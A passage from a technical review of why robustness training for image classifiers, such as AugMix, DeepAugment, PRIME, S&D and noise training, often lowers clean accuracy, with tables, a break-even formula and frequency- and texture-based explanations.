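| AugMix | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.34 | +5.35 | +5.58 |
| RandAugment | −0.63 | +2.49 | +5.35 | +5.52 | +9.38 |
| PixMix | −2.62 | +7.86 | +2.23 | +5.50 | +9.86 |
| DeepAugment | −4.43 | +12.69 | +4.76 | −9.33 | −15.57 |
| Style augmentation | −15.13 | −6.15 | −14.14 | +0.34 | −26.06 |

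The ImageNet network was a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs, with one run per augmentation. This was a shortened version of an AugMix setup that used a ResNet-50 and 90 epochs. Without augmentation, the ResNet-18 reached 69.48% clean accuracy.

A smaller network and a shorter training schedule could well turn a small gain into a small loss. *Suppress and Diversify* includes results for a ResNet-50 trained for 90 passes through the training data with various augmentations. Clean accuracy was 75.7% with ordinary training, 76.2% with AugMix and 76.5% with RandAugment. The six other techniques also raised it, and the best, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another, reached 76.9%. So the losses from AugMix and RandAugment disappear with the larger network and longer training. AugMix's loss of 0.15 points was too small to mean much anyway, since two runs of the same recipe can be expected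 to differ by about that much.

Results from Modas and colleagues also suggest that the stronger methods do worse on clean images when the network is smaller. When they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 88.0% with ordinary training to 86.3% with DeepAugment, 85.9% with PRIME and 84.9% with the two combined. AugMix raised it to 88.7%. For a ResNet-50 on full ImageNet, DeepAugment and PRIME had each scored above the ordinary model. However, the two comparisons used different datasets as well as different networks, so they don't isolate the effect of network size.

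The dataset matters too. On Tiny ImageNet, the same ResNet-18, trained for the same 50 passes, gained clean accuracy from four of the five augmentations. Tiny ImageNet has far fewer images than full ImageNet, so a network can memorise them more easily, and the variety that augmentation adds may prevent that.

The three AugMix results also seem to come from different versions of AugMix. The ready-made model gained 10.2 points on ImageNet-C. The 90-pass version lowered mCE by 3.9, equivalent to about 3 points of accuracy, and the ResNet-18 version gained almost nothing. The extra loss term may partly explain these differences. The 90-pass experiment used standard PyTorch components, which alter the images but probably left that term out.

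In Rusak's comparison, style augmentation lost ten times as much clean accuracy as stylized training and also made the network worse on corrupted images. The mix of training images is a likely cause, because stylized training kept the ordinary photographs, whereas style augmentation almost never leaves an image close to the original. *A Flat Minima Perspective* measures how far each method moves ImageNet images from the originals. Fewer than 0.1% of the style-augmented images fell within a distance of 50, compared with about 3% for AugMix. But closeness can't be the whole explanation, because DeepAugment also had about 3% within that distance and still lost 4.43 points.

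Differences in network size and training length plausibly explain why results for AugMix and RandAugment disagree. They probably explain only part of the disagreement over DeepAugment, whose effect on clean accuracy ranges from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 4.43. None of these experiments varies one factor at a time.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix all raised clean accuracy by more than five points. These gains are averages over three runs, so chance doesn't explain them, but the baselines were low, at 90.25% and 64.82%, which left more room for any augmentation to help. Modas and colleagues started from a ResNet-18 with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. AugMix added only 0.2 and 1.5 points to these baselines, while PRIME lost 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and gained 1.7 on CIFAR-100.

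### Replacing unstable filters

The method in *Suppress and Diversify*, S&D for short, changes a network's filters instead of its training images. A filter is a small grid of weights that responds to a pattern such as an edge, and S&D works on the filters in the network's first stage. At five points early in training, a program feeds these filters clean images and copies with altered contrast and added noise. It gives the current set of $K$ filters a score:

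$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R\big(P_k(x), P_k(\hat{x})\big) + \lambda\,\sigma(n/N).$$

Here $P_k(x)$ is the response of filter $k$ to the clean images and $P_k(\hat{x})$ is its response to the altered copies. $R$ measures how similar the two responses are. The last term grows with $n$, the number of checks so far out of $N = 5$. It therefore favours later sets, because filters get better at separating classes as training goes on. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

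The program picks the set with the highest score and ranks its filters by $R$. It keeps the more stable half and replaces the others with altered copies of the kept filters, made by shuffling a filter's channels and then flipping or transposing its grid. These first-stage filters then stay fixed while the rest of the network trains as usual.

The table shows the results on ImageNet. The "modern recipe" means training for much longer with several augmentations. ConvNeXt-base is a large convolutional network from 2022.

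| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary → S&D (%) | Clean accuracy of the ensemble (%) | mCE, ordinary → S&D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 → 74.5 | 75.6 | 76.7 → 72.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 → 79.5 | 79.7 | 66.5 → 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 84.0 → 82.9 | 83.4 | 53.6 → 50.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.3 → 76.3 | 78.3 | 71.7 → 68.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 → 71.6 | 71.2 | 86.2 → 84.9 |
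| VGG19 | 73.9 → 75.9 | 74.2 | 81.6 → 79.7 |

Most networks lost between one and two points of clean accuracy. The loss was just as large when the method was combined with other techniques. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix fell from 76.2% to 74.9%, and networks trained with the other augmentations lost 1.4 to 1.8 points. The paper acknowledges the trade-off and suggests that filters that are stable under corruption may suppress features that help on clean images.

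In tests on a ResNet-18, selecting filters without replacing any gave 69.3% clean accuracy and 33.5% ImageNet-C accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 32.9% for the ordinary network. Adding the replacement step changed the scores to 68.6% and 34.8%, so that step caused all of the clean-accuracy loss and most of the robustness gain. The loss recurred across eight runs with different random seeds, in which clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%.

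With S&D, VGG19, an older network, gained 2.0 points of clean accuracy and its mCE fell. VGG16 gained 1.8 points, and the small networks SqueezeNet and MobileNetV2 gained up to 1.0. Some of these gains may come from other differences in training, since the baselines are probably PyTorch's pretrained models and a newly trained VGG19 might differ from the pretrained one even without S&D. Several of the baseline mCEs match those of Hendrycks and Dietterich to the decimal, including 81.6 for VGG19 with batch normalisation.

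The ensemble in the table keeps both networks to recover the lost accuracy. The ordinary network classifies images that produce a weak first-layer response (a norm below 0.5), and the S&D network classifies the rest. This recovers 1.1 of the 1.2 points lost by the ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but only 0.5 of 1.1 for ConvNeXt-base and 0.2 of 1.2 for the ResNet-50 with the modern recipe. For VGG19, the ensemble loses most of the accuracy gain. The mCEs in the table are for the S&D network alone. The ensemble's mCE could be higher because it would send corrupted images with a weak first-layer response to the ordinary network.

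A ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe and no S&D has higher clean accuracy (80.7% against 74.5%) and a lower mCE (66.5 against 72.4) than one trained with the older recipe and S&D. Someone still using the older recipe would do better to update it before adding S&D.

*AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) uses heat maps that show which regions of an image contribute to a prediction. It trains a network to produce the same heat map for a corrupted image as the original network does for the clean one, and alternates this with ordinary training on both kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 8.6% to 7.5%. On ImageNet, the method started from a ResNet-50 with 23.9% clean error and reached an mCE 10.1 points below AugMix's.

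That comparison heavily favours AR2. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 15 corruption types at severity 3, so the mCE averages the results of 15 networks, each tested on the corruption type it was trained on. A user would also have to know which network to apply to a given image.

### How common corrupted images have to be

Whether a loss of clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often corrupted images turn up. Suppose a share $q$ of the images is corrupted. Let the ordinary model have accuracy $A$ on clean images and $B$ on corrupted ones, and let the robust model lose $c$ points on clean images and gain $g$ on corrupted ones. Their overall accuracies are

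$$(1-q)A + qB \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-q)(A-c) + q(B+g).$$

The robust model comes out ahead when $qg > (1-q)c$, and the two are level at

$$q = \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

DeepAugment with PRIME has $c = 0.6$ and $g = 21.8$, so it breaks even when about 2.7% of images are corrupted. In a batch of 1,000 images with 27 corrupted, the robust model correctly classifies about six more of the corrupted images and about six fewer of the 973 clean ones. A method that raises both accuracies is ahead for every $q$, and one that lowers both is always behind.

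| Method and what it replaces | $c$ | $g$ | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepAugment + AugMix for ordinary training | 0.3 | 20.0 | 1.5% |
| DeepAugment + PRIME for ordinary training | 0.6 | 21.8 | 2.7% |
| Stylized plus ordinary images for ordinary training | 1.5 | 6.0 | 20% |
| DeepAugment + PRIME for PRIME alone | 1.5 | 4.9 | 23% |
| PixMix for ordinary training, ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 25% |
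| S&D for ordinary training, ResNet-50 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 26% |
| DeepAugment for ordinary training, ResNet-18 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 26% |

DeepAugment with PRIME appears to lose almost no clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, but it loses more compared with PRIME alone. Going by the ResNet-50 figures from Modas and colleagues, ordinary training never gives the best overall accuracy. AugMix does when up to about 7% of images are corrupted, PRIME does from there to about 23%, and DeepAugment with PRIME does beyond that.

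A small $c$ also makes the break-even share imprecise. With the unpaired standard error of 0.27 points from the previous section, a measured loss of 0.6 points could plausibly reflect a true loss of 0.1 to 1.1 points. The break-even share for DeepAugment with PRIME would then be between about 0.3% and 5%.

The formula weights all errors equally. If a mistake on a clean image is $w$ times as bad as one on a corrupted image, $c$ becomes $wc$. With $w = 5$, DeepAugment with PRIME breaks even when 12% of images are corrupted, instead of 2.7%. If corrupted images come up mostly in dangerous situations, $w$ is below 1 and the break-even share falls.

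It also assumes that real corruptions are as mixed and as severe as those in ImageNet-C. Mild corruptions leave less accuracy to recover. If the gain were half as large, stylized training would need 33% of images to be corrupted, instead of 20%, to make up for the clean accuracy it loses. The mix can matter even more. With S&D, the ResNet-50 trained on the modern recipe improved greatly on pixelated images, but its error rose on snow, fog and changed brightness. If a camera's corrupted images mostly had fog and snow, that network would be worse on both clean and corrupted images, and no share of corrupted images would make up for the loss.

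## Loss of fine image detail as an explanation

A common explanation for the drop in clean accuracy is that training on corrupted images teaches a network to rely less on fine detail, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, because noise and blur destroy much of it. The network then misclassifies more of the clean images that differ from those of a similar class mainly in fine detail. Such images are probably common among ImageNet's many dog breeds.

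The explanation fits the evidence on noise training and adversarial training fairly well. It doesn't explain why methods such as AugMix can raise accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, and it failed one direct test on fog.

### Spatial frequency and the Fourier transform

The spatial frequency of a pattern is how many times it repeats across the image. A gradual change from bright sky to dark ground has a low frequency, while fur, fabric and pixel noise have high frequencies. The overall shape of a large object is mostly low-frequency, but its sharp edges also contain high frequencies, which is why blurring softens them.

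The two-dimensional Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies and directions. For one colour channel $X$ of an image with $N \times N$ pixels, it is

$$\hat X[u,v]=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} X[m,n]\,e^{-2\pi \mathrm{i}(um+vn)/N},$$

where $X[m,n]$ is the pixel value in row $m$ and column $n$, and $\mathrm{i}$ is the imaginary unit. The complex number $\hat X[u,v]$ describes a wave that repeats $u$ times from top to bottom and $v$ times from left to right. (If $u$ or $v$ is above $N/2$, subtracting $N$ gives the actual number of repeats, with a sign for the direction.) The size of $\hat X[u,v]$ is the wave's amplitude, or strength, and its angle is the phase, which fixes where the bright and dark bands fall. Adding all the waves together gives back the original image. The finest wave alternates from one pixel to the next, so it repeats 112 times across a 224-pixel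 image.

A low-pass filter removes the waves above a chosen frequency, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes the low-frequency waves and leaves faint edges and textures.

### How much fine detail helps on clean images

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet images. Accuracy exceeded 50% on high-pass images whose content is almost invisible to people, and 30% on low-pass images that look like blobs of colour. Coarse structure and fine detail therefore each carry a lot of information about the class. But these networks were trained on filtered images, so the result doesn't show how much a network trained on unfiltered images uses each.

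A milder low-pass filter gives a better estimate of how much fine detail contributes to clean accuracy. A ResNet-50 with such a filter in front of it reached 70.8% clean accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary network, so losing the fine detail lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They show eight test images that the network classifies correctly from the high-frequency part alone but incorrectly from the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency version looks almost the same as the original. The examples were selected, so they show that such images exist but not how common they are.

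In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding to each weight $\rho$ times each of its eight neighbours. This weakens the filters' response to fine detail, which depends on sharp differences between neighbouring weights. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.5% with $\rho = 0.1$ and to 63.1% with $\rho = 1$, while resistance to adversarial attacks rose slightly. Fine detail probably matters less than this drop suggests, because the later layers were not retrained to work with the new filters.

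Networks also learn coarse features first. After one pass through the training images, the ResNet-18 classified about 40% of them correctly from their lowest frequencies alone, and it learned to use higher frequencies later. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because coarse features predict the label better. Training only on low-frequency images gave an accuracy of up to 77.1% on the original test images, compared with at most 20.0% for training only on high-frequency images. The 20.0% is well below the 50% that Yin and colleagues measured, but they tested on filtered images, while Wang and colleagues tested on complete ones, whose strong low frequencies the high-frequency networks had never seen.

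Higher clean accuracy doesn't always come with more use of fine detail. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, made Wang's network use more fine detail. But ResNets were more accurate than older architectures and tended to use fine, high-frequency detail less.

### Sensitivity maps

Yin and colleagues measured which frequencies disturb a network by adding one wave at a time to the test images:

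$$\tilde X = X + r\,\varepsilon\,U_{u,v}.$$

$U_{u,v}$ is a single wave, scaled so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. The sign $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. They measured the network's error with waves of different frequencies and directions added one at a time, and plotted the errors as a map with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On ImageNet they used $\varepsilon = 15.7$, which changes a typical pixel of a 224-by-224 image by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ImageNet maps stop at 31 repeats of the wave per image, out of a possible 112, so they do not cover the finest detail.

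The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made a network much less sensitive to higher frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10. Another test used random noise of fixed total strength, restricted to a narrow band of frequencies. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the noise was in the lowest frequencies, but did far worse when it was in high frequencies.

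These differences help explain which corruptions each method handles well. For a corruption $C$, Yin and colleagues calculated how much of the change to the image is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. The share is large for noise. It is also fairly large for many kinds of blur, because the difference between a sharp image and its blurred copy is the detail that the blur removed. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training and adversarial training tended to help more when the share was larger, and they reduced accuracy on fog and contrast.

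The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, for five ResNet-50 networks. The low-pass and high-pass networks have a filter in front of them. Yin and colleagues applied 12 of the ImageNet-C corruptions in memory.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 70.8 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
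| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 58.0 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 44.1 | 54.1 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 34.6 | 50.7 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 68.1 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 56.9 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| All 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 52.4 | 47.9 | 58.8 |

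Noise training changed accuracy in the same direction as the low-pass filter in almost every row. Both improved accuracy on noise, blur and pixelation and lowered it on fog, contrast and clean images. The high-pass filter, which discards coarse information, instead improved accuracy on fog and contrast and lowered it on noise and blur. It also lowered clean accuracy, but only by 1.2 points.

JPEG compression is an exception. The low-pass network lost more than nine points on it, even though JPEG mainly damages fine detail, which the network ignores.

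When a method helps on some corruptions and hurts on others, its overall score depends heavily on how the results are averaged. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised average accuracy from 77% to 83%. But when Yin and colleagues calculated an mCE with the ordinary network in place of AlexNet, it improved only from 100 to 98. The ordinary network's error rate on fog was only about 10%, so the rise to 28% under noise training almost tripled fog's term in the mCE. Adversarial training raised average accuracy to 81% but worsened the mCE to 108.

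### More varied training images, and a failed test on fog

AutoAugment reduced the trade-off between robustness to high-frequency corruptions and robustness to low-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark contains both. On ImageNet, this reduced version still improved accuracy on 11 of the 12 corruptions, all except zoom blur, and raised clean accuracy by one point. On CIFAR-10-C, it reached 86% average accuracy and an mCE of 64, and clean accuracy rose from 96.3% to 96.9%.

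Yin and colleagues conclude that training on a more diverse set of alterations can reduce the trade-off. But AutoAugment's designers tuned it for clean accuracy, so its success doesn't show that diversity alone is enough. A network trained with AutoAugment is also more sensitive than an ordinary one to changes at some frequencies.

Training on low-frequency noise doesn't necessarily help with fog, even if training on high-frequency noise helps with high-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that matches the average strength of the fog corruption at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the harshest, even though the sensitivity map showed that the network had become more robust to low-frequency waves.

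They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies. Another possible reason is that fog noise does not look like fog. It matches the strength of each wave but not the phases, which carry much of an image's structure. In either case, knowing the frequencies of a corruption is not enough to choose training images that protect against it.

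### No frequency measure predicts robustness everywhere

*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) studied whether measures like these predict robustness across many models. Its ImageNet comparison included 28 standard models, five models from an ImageNet-C leaderboard, and 33 models based on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. The CLIP-based models blended the original CLIP weights with those of a version fine-tuned on ImageNet.

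One of their measures keeps the phases of a photograph and replaces its amplitudes, in 100 steps, with those of another photograph. People can usually still recognise the object, since the phases preserve most of the structure. The score is the step at which the network first changes its prediction, so a higher score means the network is less sensitive to changes in amplitude.

For the 33 models not based on CLIP, the amplitude score accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy on Gaussian noise, while clean accuracy accounted for 65%. On ImageNetV2, a set of new clean photographs, clean accuracy accounted for nearly all of the variation and the amplitude score for 67%. A closely related score, which measures how rapidly predictions fluctuate along the same path, accounted for 90% of the variation on Gaussian noise among CLIP-based models but only 14% among the others. On CIFAR-10, with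 networks trained without augmentation, none of the eight measures accounted for more than 31% of the variation on Gaussian noise.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no known measure is consistently best, although the Fourier measures are often the most predictive. They also point out that their results are correlations. Low sensitivity to amplitude could cause robustness or be another effect of whatever causes it.

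Their CIFAR-10 results compare clean and noisy accuracy within groups of networks that had the same architecture and augmentation but different weights removed by pruning. Without augmentation, networks with higher clean accuracy tended to be slightly worse on Gaussian noise. Among networks trained with Gaussian noise, those with higher clean accuracy were also better on noise, and this relationship accounted for 94% of the variation. So even if noise training lowers clean accuracy, the noise-trained networks with the best clean accuracy need not be the least robust.

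### Texture and shape

A similar explanation is that networks rely more on texture, which corruption easily destroys, than on shape. Texture and high-frequency detail overlap but are not the same. For example, a zebra's stripes photographed close up are a low-frequency texture, while the sharp outline of its head is part of its shape but depends on high frequencies.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and an ordinary ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images chose the shape 81% of the time.

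Joint training on stylized and ordinary images also lowered mCE from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues argue that relying on shape makes the model more robust, because corruption distorts local texture more easily than an object's shape. On this view, the 1.5-point drop in clean accuracy from stylized training would come from losing texture cues that help on clean images. However, the joint model's clean accuracy rose to 76.7%, above the ordinary network's, after further training on ordinary images.

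Blur doesn't fit well with a purely frequency-based account of these results. Among the distortions Geirhos and colleagues tested themselves, blur was the only one on which the network trained on stylized images did worse than the ordinary one. They suggest that paintings contain too many high frequencies and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. Relying more on shape can therefore make a network depend more on some kinds of fine detail.

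In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the effect of shape from that of stylization. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps (black-and-white line drawings made by another network) to remove texture without adding painting styles. They also trained every network in the table except the first on ordinary photographs in a second stage. The second column gives the number of images, out of 100 with conflicting shape and texture, that each network classified by shape.

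| First-stage training images | Classified by shape | Average accuracy on the 15 corruptions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, with stylized photographs added in the second stage | 62 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

A network trained on edge maps relied on shape more than one trained on stylized photographs, but it was less accurate on corrupted images than the ordinary network. The most robust network relied on shape less than any other except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization acts as strong data augmentation and that the greater reliance on shape is mostly a by-product. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings, which supports this view.

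All the networks had a clean accuracy of about 87%, so the experiment shows no loss of clean accuracy from relying on shape. But its validation set had only 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. Mummadi and colleagues also gave the edge maps only one hundredth the weight of the photographs in the second stage, because a larger weight preserved the reliance on shape but lowered clean accuracy.

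Another of their experiments suggests that an ordinary network already has robust features but gives them too little weight. They kept the network's filters fixed and retrained only the scale and offset values in its normalisation layers, on one corruption at a time. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network had trained on the same corruption it was tested on, but the result still shows that it could classify blurred images without new filters.

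Researchers have since also questioned whether ordinary networks depend so heavily on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the images used by Geirhos and colleagues have the conflicting texture across the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

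Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of their accuracy on the original images networks kept. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture and 83% when the image was cut into a 3-by-3 grid and the pieces were shuffled. It kept only 28% with a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as an ear or a wheel. They conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. But shuffling also creates many artificial edges, which may cause some of the drop. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% on the 6-by-6 grid, so the weakness depends heavily on training.

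The texture filter removed about half of the high-frequency energy, and the network lost a fifth of its accuracy. Like the frequency experiments, this result shows that fine detail helps the network classify clean images but is not its main source of information.

### Robustness that fades during training

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly each layer of a ResNet-18 responded to clean images and their corrupted copies at different points in training. In the first layers, similarity was highest early in training and then declined, especially for severe corruptions. Deeper layers showed no such decline.

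They then tried to stop the decline by freezing the first layers early and training the rest of the network as usual. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. A variant that resets the first layers to an earlier state partway through training, and then changes them only slowly, reached 43.1%.

On ImageNet-100, early freezing had little effect on the clean accuracy of two small networks with different designs. MobileNetV2's clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2%, a difference of about 20 of the 5,000 validation images, which could be chance. Its mCE fell from 95.8 to 92.8. EfficientFormer-L1's clean accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.5%.

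Clean accuracy fell more on full ImageNet. The table shows the results when Yang and colleagues added early freezing to five existing training methods. The last column is for ImageNet-C̄, whose corruptions Mintun and colleagues chose to look unlike those of ImageNet-C.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-C̄, mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AugMix | 76.1 → 76.2 | 71.7 → 70.8 | 74.0 → 73.6 |
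| AutoAugment | 76.4 → 74.3 | 73.2 → 70.6 | 76.9 → 78.6 |
| CutMix | 76.9 → 74.3 | 76.9 → 73.4 | 76.4 → 76.9 |
| Label smoothing | 76.6 → 74.5 | 75.2 → 72.7 | 77.1 → 77.7 |
| Dropout | 76.3 → 73.9 | 76.4 → 73.0 | 78.6 → 77.7 |

Four of the five networks lost between 2.1 and 2.6 points of clean accuracy. The fifth, trained with AugMix, lost none but also gained the least robustness. On ImageNet-C̄, three of the five got worse, so part of the improvement seems to be specific to the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

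Yang and colleagues found that the first layers' responses to clean and corrupted images grow less alike during training, and that freezing these layers early improves ImageNet-C scores. They interpret this as showing that robust features emerge early in these layers and that later training erodes them. It is less certain that useful features emerge first. When the researchers froze the first layers of a ResNet-18 at different times, from the start of training to 40 passes through the data, robustness declined slightly with later freezing. Layers frozen at the start keep their random initial weights, so they have no learned features to preserve. A simpler reading is that training the first layers on clean images makes them more sensitive to corruption, and that any early freeze limits this.

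Networks learn coarse features before finer ones, so freezing the first layers early may keep them from becoming sensitive to fine detail. Yang and colleagues' sensitivity maps show fewer errors at medium and high frequencies after freezing. The two-point drop in clean accuracy also fits the fine-detail explanation, if the later training of these layers mainly helps with detail in clean images. Yang and colleagues didn't test this link directly.

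### Where the explanation applies

The explanation is strongest for noise, pixelation and most kinds of blur, and for methods that push a network towards low frequencies. These methods include adding Gaussian noise to every training image, adversarial training, low-pass filtering and perhaps early freezing. The explanation also accounts for their lower accuracy on fog and low contrast. In an extreme case, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested had 6% accuracy on fog.

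Loss of fine detail is a weaker explanation for stylized training. The network trained on stylized images alone became more sensitive to blur, so the lower clean accuracy may have more to do with misleading textures than with neglected detail. AutoAugment, AugMix and PRIME can raise both clean and corruption accuracy, so a network does not always have to give up useful detail to become robust.

The last step of the explanation is also an inference. If noise training lowers clean accuracy because the network neglects fine detail, the clean images it newly misclassifies should mostly be ones that the ordinary network gets wrong after a low-pass filter. Comparing the two sets of images would test this, but the studies above report only overall accuracies.

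Even with Gaussian noise alone, the loss depends on more than the type of damage. When Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image, accuracy fell by two points on clean images and about ten on fog. Both losses were much smaller when Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean. A network that keeps seeing clean images during training may learn to use fine detail where it is intact and ignore it where it is damaged.

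## Model capacity and the mix of clean and altered training images

A network has a limited number of weights and training steps, and robustness training uses part of both on altered images. If too little is left for clean images, clean accuracy falls. This explanation applies regardless of which details an alteration destroys. If it is correct, clean accuracy should fall less when the network is larger, the training is longer, the alterations are milder or more of the training images are clean. Experiments support the prediction about network size and partly support the one about milder alterations. Results on the share of clean images are mixed, and few controlled experiments have tested training length.

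### The training loss as a weighted sum

Let $f_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, let $\ell$ be its loss on one image, and let $a(x)$ be a randomly altered copy of the image $x$. Training with a share $w$ of altered images minimises

$$L(\theta) = (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(a(x)),y)\big].$$

Ordinary training has $w=0$. With $w=1$ the network sees only altered images, and the half-clean batches of Rusak and colleagues have $w=\tfrac12$.

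If one setting of the weights minimised both terms, $w$ would hardly matter. A small network may have no such setting. Suppose, as a simplification, that a network has a single weight. The clean loss is lowest at one value of it and the altered loss at another, a distance $d$ away, and each loss rises by $\tfrac{h}{2}$ times the squared distance from its own minimum. Training then settles a fraction $w$ of the way from the clean optimum to the altered one, and the losses exceed their minimums by

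$$\tfrac{h}{2}\,w^2 d^2 \ \text{(clean)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{h}{2}\,(1-w)^2 d^2 \ \text{(altered)}.$$

At $w=\tfrac12$, the penalty on clean images is only a quarter of what it would be at $w=1$, while the penalty on altered images has already fallen by three quarters. Real networks are far more complicated, but this pattern could help explain why clean accuracy fell more in Yin and colleagues' experiments, which added noise to every image, than in Rusak and colleagues' experiments, which added it to half of them.

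Under this account, stronger alterations increase $d$. A larger network reduces $d$ because it has the capacity to handle clean and altered images differently. A short training run can end before either loss gets near its minimum.

Altered images can also raise clean accuracy, because they make the training set harder to memorise and so reduce overfitting. A network that is large for its dataset benefits most. The measured change in clean accuracy combines this benefit with the loss caused by training on altered images, so it can be a net gain.

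### Changing the share of clean images

Modas and colleagues varied the share of clean images in a test of PRIME. Before training, they added between one and ten altered copies of every image to the training set, so the clean share ranged from a half down to an eleventh. They shortened training in proportion to keep the number of weight updates the same. A ResNet-18's clean accuracy stayed around 87% on ImageNet-100 and 93.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.0% and 95.0% under ordinary training. Accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images rose from 65% with one altered copy to 67.2% with four.

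One reason the drop in clean accuracy does not grow here, despite the weighted loss, may be that PRIME's images are themselves partly clean. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) reports that each blend contains three altered versions. The original is the fourth ingredient, and the random weights favour none of the four, so the original makes up a quarter of the blend on average. Additional copies also add variety, which may offset some of the drop in clean accuracy.

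Another PRIME experiment is harder to explain by a shortage of capacity. When the ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet-100 with only one of the three kinds of alteration, its clean accuracy was 87.3% (filters), 87.0% (warps) or 86.9% (colour changes). With all three, its clean accuracy was 87.1%, and its accuracy on corrupted images was 68.8%, against 64.1% for the best single kind. If the network had lacked capacity, training on all three kinds should have reduced its clean accuracy more than training on one. The comparison can't rule out a small extra loss, because each clean accuracy has a standard error of about half a point on the 5,000 test images.

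Changing the loss had a larger effect. Adding AugMix's consistency term lowered PRIME's clean accuracy from 87.1% to 85.9% and raised its corruption accuracy from 68.8% to 71.6%. The same term raised both accuracies for AugMix, which alters images more mildly.

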